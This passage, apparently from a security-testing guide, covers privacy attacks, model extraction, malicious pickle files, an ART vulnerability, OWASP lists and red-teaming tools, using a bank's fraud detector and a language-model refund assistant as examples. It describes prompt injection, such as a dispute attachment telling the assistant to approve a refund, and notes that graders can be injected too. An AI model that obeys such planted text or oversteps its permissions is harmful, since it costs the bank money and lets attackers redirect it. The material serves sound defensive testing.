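ART has several membership inference attacks. One trains a second classifier to recognise training-set members from the target model's outputs. A simpler one labels a record a member whenever the target model classifies it correctly. This rule has no threshold to adjust, and its false-positive rate equals the model's accuracy on new data, so if the model is 92% accurate on new data, the rule labels 92% of non-members as members. Version 1.17.0 added black-box attacks that don't need the true labels, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases*.

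ML Privacy Meter and the tests in Google's TensorFlow Privacy are the best-known dedicated tools. Carlini and colleagues put their LiRA code in the TensorFlow Privacy repository. The bank should check that the attack in whichever tool it uses sets a threshold for each record, since *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also concludes that this greatly improves membership inference.

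The bank should run the test twice, once with the full scores and once with only what an outsider sees, which for a customer may be just that the bank accepted a payment. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends hiding confidence scores because many attacks rely on detailed outputs. The difference between the two results shows how much protection hiding the scores gives.

Language models are harder to test. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and LiRA identified 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But they trained it on the same text 20 times, whereas developers of large models typically use most documents once or a few times, which should make members harder to identify. Testers are also unlikely to train 256 copies of a frontier model, so they have to use weaker attacks, which may fail even if the model leaks information about its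 training data. The web also contains many near-copies of the same text, so it isn't always clear what counts as a non-member.

### Inversion

Inversion tests come in two kinds. *Model inversion and membership inference*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls them typical instance reconstruction and attribute inference.

For reconstruction, the tester starts with a blank or random input and repeatedly changes it to raise the model's score for one class. This is similar to an evasion attack, but with no limit on the size of the change. The final input should show what the model associates with that class. ART's version, MIFace, uses the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on decision trees.

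A reconstruction usually can't be marked right or wrong the way a membership guess can, because it is a composite with no single record to check it against. The harm it could do depends on what the model's classes are. If the bank inverts its "fraud" class and gets a large payment at 3 a.m. to an electronics shop, it has learned what fraud looks like without exposing anyone. In a face recognition model where each class is one person, the same method could produce a recognisable portrait.

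Numerical scores don't settle whether a reconstructed face shows someone in the training data. A tester might measure the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest training photograph, but a blurred average of all faces can be fairly close to most photographs without resembling anyone. A tester could also use a second face recognition model to identify the person in the picture, but that model may respond to patterns that people can't see, as in an adversarial example. Human judgments are more convincing, provided the judges also see reconstructions of people who weren't in the training data.

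Attribute inference is easier to score because the owner knows the missing value. The attacker knows the rest of a customer's record, tries each possible value for the missing field, and picks the one that best fits the model's output. Suppose the attack is right 74% of the time about whether customers earn above a certain amount. If 70% of customers do, always answering "yes" would be right 70% of the time, so the attack added only four points. The tester should also run the attack on people who were not in the training data. If it is right 74% of the time for them too, the model has learned a general link between income and spending, and the result doesn't show that training on someone's record exposed that person.

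Redaction helps protect against inversion by keeping sensitive fields from the model, and it is simpler to test. RAND links both ML03 and ML04 to detecting and redacting sensitive information before a system processes it. The bank can plant fake card numbers in a copy of the training table and check that the redaction step removes them.

### Extraction by query

In an extraction test, the tester acts as a customer who wants a copy of the model. They collect inputs from outside the bank's training data, send them to the model, train a copy on the answers, and compare the copy with the original on new inputs. The main result is a curve showing how closely the copy agrees with the original after different numbers of queries, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. ART's Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets automate the copying, but the tester still has to supply realistic inputs.

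An attacker can copy a very simple model with a few queries. The four-feature fraud detector from earlier sections multiplies the features by 2, −1, 3 and 1 and adds a constant. If it returns its raw score, an attacker can learn the constant by submitting a payment with every feature at zero, then learn the four weights by setting each feature to 1 in turn. These five queries copy the model exactly, though attackers usually have to settle for an approximation.

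If the bank returns only "accept" or "decline" and hides the scores, the attacker can still reproduce every decision, but needs 40 or 50 queries instead of five. The attacker starts from a declined payment and changes one feature until the decision flips. Repeatedly halving the interval locates that point to within a thousandth of the range in ten queries. The distances from the starting payment to the flip point for each of the four features give the relative sizes of the weights. Together with the starting payment, these are enough to predict every decision.

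Agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose the original model flags 100 of 10,000 test payments, and the copy flags 90, including 70 of those 100. They disagree on 50 payments, so agreement is 99.5%. A model that never flags anything would still score 99%. The tester should also report that the copy flagged 70 of the 100 payments that the original flagged.

OWASP AI Exchange's *5. AI security testing* notes that a thief can use a copy of a model to craft attacks on the original. So a more practical measure is to craft adversarial payments against the copy and count how many get past the original. A copy with mediocre agreement may still be good enough for this.

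The tester should also convert the number of queries into time. If an attack needs 50,000 queries and the bank allows 100 per account each day, an attacker would need 500 days with one account but only ten with 50. The tester can run the queries through the live interface to see whether the limits work and whether anyone notices.

None of this applies to a thief who downloads the model file, because that copy matches the original on every input and can be taken without querying the model. A penetration tester looks for the file in open storage, old backups and shared folders, and tries to download it using accounts that shouldn't have access. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* says the engineering environment also needs protection against leaks of intellectual property. The backups that OWASP recommends under ML05 also need protection, since they are additional copies.

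### Model files that run code

To save a trained model, engineers serialise it, which means turning it into a file that a program can load later. Python's usual method, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the object. Some instructions call a function by name. In a normal file, that function might rebuild a table of parameters, but an attacker can substitute one that runs a system command. Python follows the instructions while loading the file, so the command runs before the model makes any predictions.

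Model-file scanners such as picklescan and ModelScan read these instructions without running them and report suspicious calls. They can catch a file that starts a command shell or evaluates text as code. A scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions will miss any that aren't on it, including a harmless-looking function in an installed library that runs commands. Allowing only functions known to be safe is stricter, but it also rejects harmless models with unusual components. A scanner may also fail on a damaged or unfamiliar file that the loading program still accepts.

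Scanners don't examine what the model has learned. A model with a backdoor in its parameters passes because it contains only ordinary numbers. The safetensors format stores numbers and descriptions of their layout but no instructions, so it removes the danger of code in a pickle file but doesn't prevent backdoors in the parameters.

A bank can test its defences with a harmless fake model whose instructions only create an empty text file. It puts the fake model through the normal approval process on an isolated machine. If the text file appears, an attacker's code would have run too.

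Signing adds evidence about where a file came from. The supplier signs the model with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. An intruder who changes the file can also replace a bare checksum, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The tester should check that the bank's system refuses a file with one altered byte, a file with no signature, a file signed with the wrong key, and an old version with a valid signature but a known fault. A valid signature doesn't make the model safe, because a supplier can unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

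A bill of materials is an inventory of the libraries, base models and datasets in a system, with their versions. It doesn't detect flaws by itself, but when someone announces one, the bank can search the inventory for the affected version instead of asking every team.

### The flaw in ART

ART, for example, includes a component that tests a model's robustness on Kubeflow, a platform for running machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) says that in ART 1.20.1 and earlier, the component loads model files with PyTorch's torch.load function without setting "weights_only=True", the option that restricts which objects a file can create. An attacker who can put a file in the storage the job reads from, or change the identifier of the model to load, can run any code on the testing machine.

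OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVD had not published its own score by early June 2026. The 9.8 is based on an attacker who needs no account, which fits a service that accepts models from strangers. At a bank where only a few engineers can write to the storage, an attacker would first have to break in. OpenCVE also put the probability of exploitation below 1% and listed no known attacks.

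The developers released no official fix in the months after publication. OpenCVE listed no patch or workaround from them, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), last modified on 8 July, gives no fixed version. OpenCVE suggests that users add the missing option themselves and restrict access to the storage.

From version 2.6, PyTorch applies the restriction by default, so ART's call should be safer there even without the option. Version 2.6 also fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in torch.load that let a malicious file run code despite the restriction. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on the PyTorch developers' forum, a user who couldn't upgrade tried to copy ten changes into the older version and got several errors. Someone replied that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they generally shouldn't do, but security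 testers often have to.

Two more flaws in the same ART component come from settings that it evaluates as Python code, including the loss function and the clip values. CERT.hr, Croatia's computer emergency team, describes them in *CVE-2026-31228* and *CVE-2026-31230*. Both have a score of 9.8, and safer loading of model files fixes neither.

The ART session described earlier doesn't use the Kubeflow component, so these flaws wouldn't affect it. A bank that does use the component should isolate it from live data and deployed models, as it would for a poisoning test. The bank should also list its testing tools in the bill of materials, since an inventory of the payment system alone would leave ART out.

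OWASP's *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)* (2023), a Japanese translation of a version other than v0.3, extends ML06 to the platforms where engineers build and run models. It also recommends a dependency checker, which compares installed package versions with a database of known flaws. Such a tool could have warned the bank about ART, though there was no newer version to install.

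### Tampered outputs

ART alters inputs, training data and models, so it can't test for ML09, in which an intruder alters the decision after the model has made it. A penetration tester instead intercepts the message between the fraud model and the payment system, changes the decision, and sees whether the payment goes through.

The bank's system should reject the altered message because its digital signature no longer matches. The tester should also save a genuine "accept" and attach it to a different payment. This substitution will work if the signature covers only the decision, so the signature needs to cover the payment's number and the time as well. An encrypted connection protects the message in transit but doesn't help if the intruder controls the computer at either end.

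OWASP also recommends checking outputs for unexpected values. This would catch a fraud score of 400 on a scale of 0 to 100, but not a forged "accept", which looks the same as a real one. A better check is to compare the model's log with the payment system's log and investigate every payment on which they differ. The tester can try to edit both logs to find out whether the bank would notice.

### Matching the ten entries to tools

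Most entries need more than one kind of test, and a review of the system has to establish who could carry out the attack.

| Entry | With an adversarial library | With another tool | Only by review of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | Yes: ART, Foolbox or TextAttack | Tests of input validation | Which fields an attacker controls |
| ML02 Data poisoning | Yes: ART, on a copy of the data | BackdoorBench, data checks | Who can add or label records |
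| ML03 Model inversion | Partly: ART runs the attacks, but scoring is difficult | Tests of redaction | Whether the model needs the sensitive fields |
| ML04 Membership inference | Yes: ART | TensorFlow Privacy, ML Privacy Meter | Who can see the scores |
| ML05 Model theft | Yes for extraction by query: ART | Penetration test for theft of the file | Who holds copies, and under what contract |
| ML06 Supply chain | No | File scanner, signature check, dependency checker | How the team chooses suppliers |
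| ML07 Transfer learning | Yes: plant a backdoor with ART, then fine-tune | Trigger reconstruction | Where the base model came from |
| ML08 Model skewing | Partly: the tester has to simulate the feedback loop | Monitoring for unusual feedback | Who can influence feedback, and when corrections arrive |
| ML09 Output integrity | No | Penetration test, signature check, log comparison | Which systems handle the output |
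| ML10 Model poisoning | Partly: ART can create altered models to test detectors | Checksum and signature checks, penetration test | Who can replace an approved model |

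## What do the list and the libraries leave out?

The OWASP ML list and the testing libraries suit a model like the bank's fraud detector, which receives a record in a fixed format and returns a score. Suppose the bank also has a customer-service assistant, built on a language model, that reads customers' messages and attached documents, looks up accounts, sends emails and refunds disputed payments. Testing the assistant takes different methods because an attacker needs only to write to it.

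### Attacks in ordinary language

In prompt injection, input to a language model changes its behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). An attacker can type the input into the chat or put it somewhere the assistant will read it. For example, a document attached to a dispute might include an instruction to approve the refund.

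The definition of ML01 is broad enough to cover this, but the entry's scenarios and countermeasures are about classifiers, and so are the evasion attacks in the libraries.

A perturbation budget doesn't describe prompt injection, because there is no original input that the attacker has to stay close to. The attacker writes a new text of any length, and its meaning can be obvious to a person. A tester could count how many characters differ from a harmless document, but the count would be unrelated to the harm. For example, changing "refund £10" to "refund £10000" adds only three characters. TextAttack's limits on changes of meaning don't help either, since this attack works through the meaning of the text.

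The threat model therefore has to describe which texts the assistant reads, who can write in them, how often an attacker can try, and which outcome counts as a success.

Conventional software had a similar problem with databases, where a stranger could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the stranger's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a security company, told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. He thinks every countermeasure makes the attack less likely to work, but none rules it out.

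That matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

### The permissions around the model

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 0.1% of them succeed. If the payment system caps each of the assistant's refunds at £50, the ten successes cost the bank at most £500. With a cap of £5,000, they could cost £50,000. The model and the attack success rate are the same in both cases, so the bank can't estimate its loss by testing the model alone.

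OWASP calls the problem excessive agency and attributes it mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. In the bank's case, the assistant might have a tool it never needs, such as one for closing accounts, or access to every customer's record when it is talking to only one. It might also make large refunds without asking anyone.

Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's work on language-model risks, recommends read-only tools and requests that carry only the current user's access rights. He also recommends a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises reading his argument with both roles in mind. The advice is fairly ordinary security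 practice, though, and a bank could follow most of it without buying anything from Exabeam.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this approach. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough agency to find and repair its own faults, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on each run. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. His objection to approving every step is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a refund cap, which works without anyone predicting what the assistant will do. Detecting a bad refund quickly also helps little if the money has already been paid out.

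### Failures without an attacker

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. The fraud detector may get worse because customers start shopping differently, which engineers call drift. ML08 covers only deliberate skewing, but ordinary drift is probably more common. A robustness test on last year's payments won't reveal it. The bank has to compare recent payments with the training data and, once investigators have labelled those payments, measure the model's accuracy again.

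Bias can be hard to see in an overall figure. If the detector declines 1% of honest payments overall but 3% of those from one tenth of customers, perhaps people who have recently arrived from abroad, it declines only about 0.8% of everyone else's. The bank will find this only if it calculates the rate for each group. ART's attacks don't calculate these rates, and a model can have high robust accuracy and still have a high error rate for one group. Separate libraries such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 compare error rates between groups.

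Ordinary errors become more serious when other software acts on a model's output. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security testing tools, describes a coding assistant that reports a serious but nonexistent vulnerability, which an engineer spends three hours looking for. If the bank's assistant misreads a date and refunds a payment that doesn't qualify, the bank loses as much money as it would if an attacker had caused the refund.

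### The 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP covers many of these gaps in a separate list, the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. Infosecurity Magazine gives the list's publication date as 4 August 2026, while OWASP (2026) dates its resource page 3 August.

| 2026 entry | Place in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intentions |
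| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or credentials |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models, add-on parameters, software packages or datasets |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Tampering with data for training, fine-tuning or document search |
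| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Unlimited use of the model, leading to outages, large bills or model extraction |
| LLM07 Misinformation | 9 | Believable errors that people or software act on |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Disclosure of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users aren't meant to see |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Faults in the searchable store from which a model retrieves documents |
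| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | 5 | Other software using the model's output without checking it |

Poisoning has one entry here, compared with four on the OWASP ML list. Misinformation can occur without an attacker. Several other entries concern the application around the model. With improper output handling, for example, a web page might run code contained in the model's reply. Under LLM09, one customer of a shared system may be able to infer the contents of another's documents even when both have to log in, according to SC Media.

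Unbounded consumption resembles the energy-latency attacks in NIST's taxonomy, but an agent makes it worse. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, such as repeated calls to the model and searches of outside services. A limit on requests per minute doesn't limit how many operations each request sets off, so the bank also needs limits on spending and on steps per task.

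The order of the list is a poor guide to what to fix first. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language overview, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the entries in rings, with ways into the system on the outside and the final harm at the centre. Between them are four entries that mostly make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. An injected instruction may produce only a silly reply if the bank has dealt with those four. In the diagram, defenders start at the centre by deciding which harm the system can least tolerate, then work outwards.

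Anyone who cites the list should check the edition, because Eric found that OWASP's main page for it still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. An appendix to the new edition links its entries to nine other security frameworks. Invicti names all nine, and the OWASP ML list is not among them.

### Why prompt injection has few recorded incidents

Practitioners' votes decided earlier editions. For 2026, OWASP weighted the vote at 75% and incident data at 25%. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Automated classifiers sorted 6,639 of them, and the other 14% or so lacked enough detail. The databases may describe some kinds of incident in less detail than others.

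The most informative differences between the incident data and the vote were over misinformation and prompt injection. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by incidents, so it rose two places. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to what it calls a "defense effect". Teams work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database, and the count therefore understates the risk. That could be true, but there are other explanations:

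- Someone who reports an incident may record its result, such as leaked data, and not the injected instruction that led to it. The classifiers would then sort it under another entry.
- Vulnerability databases mostly record faults in particular products. A weakness shared by all language models may not get an entry for each application.
- Victims may not notice the attack, or may have no reason to publish it.
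- Attackers may so far have found easier ways to make money.

The 6,639 incidents don't include failed attacks, so they can't show which explanation is right. Ten successful injections in a database may have come from 20 attempts or 20 million.

Better data could test OWASP's explanation. If defences are keeping the count low, companies' logs should show many blocked attempts, and similar applications with weaker defences should suffer more successful attacks. Researchers could also reread a sample of incidents and record the cause separately from the harm. They could start with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset that links incidents to the 2025 edition of the list and other frameworks, though it wouldn't supply the missing failures.

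Until someone does this work, Invicti goes too far in concluding that low counts "mean the defenses are working". That conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's own statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. This should produce more successful attacks unless protections outside the model are stopping them.

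If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the places, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents, would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry in second place on both measures would have scored 2 and ranked above it. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than places, such as vote totals, or allowed for the defense effect. In either case, first place mainly reflects practitioners' judgement, which may well be right, since the people voting see attacks that never become public.

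### OWASP's other guides

The language-model list covers models used as components of an application. Once the model becomes "an actor, with tools it can call", as the project leads put it in Help Net Security, the risk belongs in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. Its entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, include rogue agents and goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The bank's assistant sends emails and makes refunds, so its developers need both lists.

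These lists help a team recognise risks. Three other OWASP projects have different uses:

- The AI Exchange is a reference guide, and the best place to look when an entry on the OWASP ML list is vague or wrong.
- The AI Testing Guide is for the people running the tests. It divides them into tests of the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data, and describes for each what to try and what a failure looks like.
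- The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a set of requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met. A bank could put these requirements in a supplier's contract, which would be difficult with a list of risks.

In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had also received a donation of the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits on an agent while it runs. A team with time for only one of these documents should probably read the AI Exchange, because it covers both the fraud detector and the assistant.

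### Garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

Testing tools for language models generally have three parts. A generator supplies the prompts, the target (the model or application under test) answers them, and a grader decides whether each answer is a failure. The tool then reports the share of failures as an attack success rate.

Garak, from Nvidia, comes with a large collection of prompts that test for known weaknesses, and runs them with little preparation. PyRIT, from Microsoft, can use a second language model to read the target's answer and write the next message, so the attack develops over a conversation. With promptfoo, developers write a configuration file that describes their application and the checks it should pass. They can then rerun the same tests whenever they change the application.

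The same prompt can get a different answer each time, so the tester should send it repeatedly and report the number of attempts. The tester should also attack the whole application, not just the model, because the bank's refund cap and access rules exist only in the application.

The grader is the weakest part. Simple graders, which search for particular words, are fast and consistent, but they miss harmful answers that are worded unexpectedly and flag harmless ones that contain those words. Many tools therefore use another language model as the grader, which judges meaning more accurately but makes its own mistakes.

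A small error rate in the grader can ruin the result when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are really harmful. The grader catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the 980 harmless answers, which is 49. The tester reports 67 failures, or 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. If people check a sample of the grader's decisions, the tester can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

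Here s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. This gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in f. If the sample had given an f of 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.1%. The grader may also be stricter with one model's style of writing than another's, which would make even a comparison between two models unreliable.

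The grader also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. When testing an agent, the tester can often avoid this problem by checking what the agent did rather than relying on what it wrote. For example, the tester can check the payment system's log to see whether a refund went through.

### How the choice of tool limits a test

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that every tool has a built-in threat model. Its example is a bank that hires people to try to break into its vault. Giving them lockpicks tests the locks, while giving them personnel files tests whether someone can talk an employee into opening the vault. A bank worried about the second kind of attack would learn little from a team with lockpicks, and might feel safer than it should if that team failed.

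The same applies to software testing tools. CSET gives the example of a tool that uses prompt injection to try to make a company's assistant email out confidential data. A good result on this test doesn't show whether the assistant might destroy the company's systems by itself while working for an honest user, because the two cases differ in who gives the instructions, the kind of harm and its consequences.

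CSET surveyed 23 resources for testing AI systems, 18 of which could run tests directly, and placed the tools on a range from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. Benchmark-style tools such as garak come with their own prompts, which makes them convenient but limits testers to the threats the developer had in mind. Evaluation harnesses such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, can run almost any test, but testers must supply the data and write the code. A team without programmers may therefore have to accept whichever threats a ready-made tool covers. A fixed set of prompts doesn't include new attacks until a developer adds them, and many of the tools have no active developer.

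More than half of the tools used a language model as a grader. CSET found no explicit provision for human graders in any of the tools, and no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the automated graders are. It also warns that a single success rate hides the differences between individual answers. Testers should prefer a tool that saves every prompt and answer, because otherwise they can't check the grader afterwards.

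The survey doesn't measure how many threats real teams miss. CSET found the tools through contacts in the testing community, so they may not be representative. But the survey's central argument is hard to dispute and applies to the older libraries too. Silva and colleagues' intrusion detector looked much safer against attacks designed for images than against one designed for tabular data. The bank should write its threat model first and then look for a tool that matches, even if that means writing some tests itself.

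### The law and the standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It covers errors and faults as well as attacks, and requires developers to reduce the risk that a system which keeps learning will pick up bias from its own outputs. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These are close to the four threats that ART covers.

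The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and specifies no attack or tool, so a score of 54% is not a pass or a fail by itself. The developer has to show that the score is adequate for the system's purpose and risks.

The bank's fraud detector may not have to comply, because the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. A model that decides who gets a loan would normally be covered.

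The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems with sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

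Technical standards should eventually make Article 15 more concrete. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a draft standard, prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. If the European Commission accepts the final version and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it can presume that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers, but following the draft doesn't allow that presumption.

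ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard in preparation, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. By 2025 it had reached the stage at which national standards bodies vote on a full draft, so a team should check for a final text before citing it. Because it offers guidance, it is better suited to planning a security programme than to proving compliance.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already applies in part. Since 11 September 2026, it has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team when someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Constantin reports penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If the bank lets its own assistant refund any amount, that mistake would generally not have to be reported under the law,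 even if an attacker used it to empty an account.

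## Do attackers and development teams behave as the tests assume?

A robustness test assumes that a team runs it and that a real attacker would search for adversarial examples about as hard as the tester does. Surveys and incident records give some evidence about both, most of it from 2020 to 2023.

### How many teams test their models

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), Microsoft researchers interviewed developers and security staff at each of 28 organisations. Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they didn't, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

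Each organisation also picked the attack that would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, only two chose ordinary adversarial examples, and none chose supply chain attacks. (The published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be wrong.) CleverHans and Foolbox contain only evasion attacks, so they would have been little help against the attacks most of these organisations feared. Many of the security analysts also wrongly assumed that the algorithms in frameworks such as PyTorch already resisted attacks.

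The sample included no startups, and 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release or considered doing so, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. The job advertisement didn't mention security, so it should not have attracted mainly people who already cared about it. But a sample of 21 freelancers can't show what share of all teams test their models, and Mink and colleagues don't claim that it does.

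Some newer studies add little on this point. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed just 12 professionals, some recruited through a 2023 conference. *Organization Matters* (2025) and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed people who already test generative AI by attacking it, so the interviews can't show how many teams do no testing.

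### Why teams skip the tests

The people Mink and colleagues interviewed mostly learned what their projects, clients or degrees required, which rarely included attacks on models. Only one, a defence contractor, remembered being assigned a task that involved such attacks. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing emails. Research papers had the technical detail, but several people found them hard to read and harder to apply. Three had come across the subject at university, but none of them could describe a defence.

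Even the people who wanted to protect a model often didn't know whose job it was, because the security team and the machine-learning team rarely spoke to each other. They also lacked production-ready software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes the same problem with tools for attacking AI systems, which are largely research code that nobody regularly maintains. The release dates of CleverHans and Counterfit are consistent with this lack of maintenance.

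Some teams may be right not to guard against attacks. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants forecast sales, and it is hard to see who would gain by manipulating a sales forecast. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners why they considered particular attacks relevant or irrelevant (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data, and for evasion it was that they couldn't reach the inputs. Others doubted that any attacker would be motivated enough. The argument about inputs doesn't apply to a bank's fraud detector, since anyone with a stolen card can send it an input.

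These answers are self-reports, and nobody checked whether the data were out of reach. Grosse and colleagues did check the ratings by including an invented attack in which training data delete the model. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so they weren't answering at random. Some still reported high concern about it, which suggests concern alone is weak evidence of a threat.

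People who knew more about attacks on machine learning also worried about them more. Kakkad and colleagues report something similar for people with a background in security, though they ran six statistical tests on 12 people. People may worry more because learning about the attacks shows them a real danger, or those who already worry may be more likely to study the subject.

### How often practitioners notice an attack

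Of Grosse and colleagues' 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. The number shrinks when one reads their descriptions:

| What the participant described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack unrelated to machine learning, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

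Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused these on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In one of the poisoning reports, staff who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. OWASP's ML02 scenario is similar, except that its labellers are bribed.

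That leaves at most three deliberate attacks on a model among the reports clear enough to classify. The rate could be too low, because a team that doesn't monitor its model will miss attacks. It could also be too high for the industry as a whole, because the researchers recruited partly in online communities, including one for ART, where people are more likely than most to recognise an attack. Either way, it doesn't support a 2020 prediction by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022 (quoted in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022).

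### What outsiders can reach

A second survey covered access instead of attacks. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what a third party could see or change in one of their AI projects (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023).

White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of participants, and black-box evasion for 34.6%. The totals include people who skipped questions, so the shares among those who answered are somewhat higher. The survey also counts a company's clients as insiders, so the figures leave out paying customers who could attack a model that strangers can't reach.

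The survey then compared the number of queries outsiders could make with the number that published attacks need:

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model theft papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
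| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that access is usually all or nothing, while researchers concentrate on the cases in between. This mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit. In the table, 16.7% of projects allow the 100,000 queries that some attacks need. Reducing an attack's requirement to 1,000 queries adds only 7.4 percentage points. Reducing it to a few dozen could add up to 20 more, so the bank has good reason to include an attack with a very small query limit in its tests.

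Poisoning research assumes even greater access. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 tested attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three tested attacks that altered more. In the survey, 71.6% of participants said that outsiders couldn't access their training data. Some of that data still came from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it before the company collected it. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the share of data from public sources as a rough measure of what an attacker could change. Fewer than 11% of participants got between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and 30.3% got none there.

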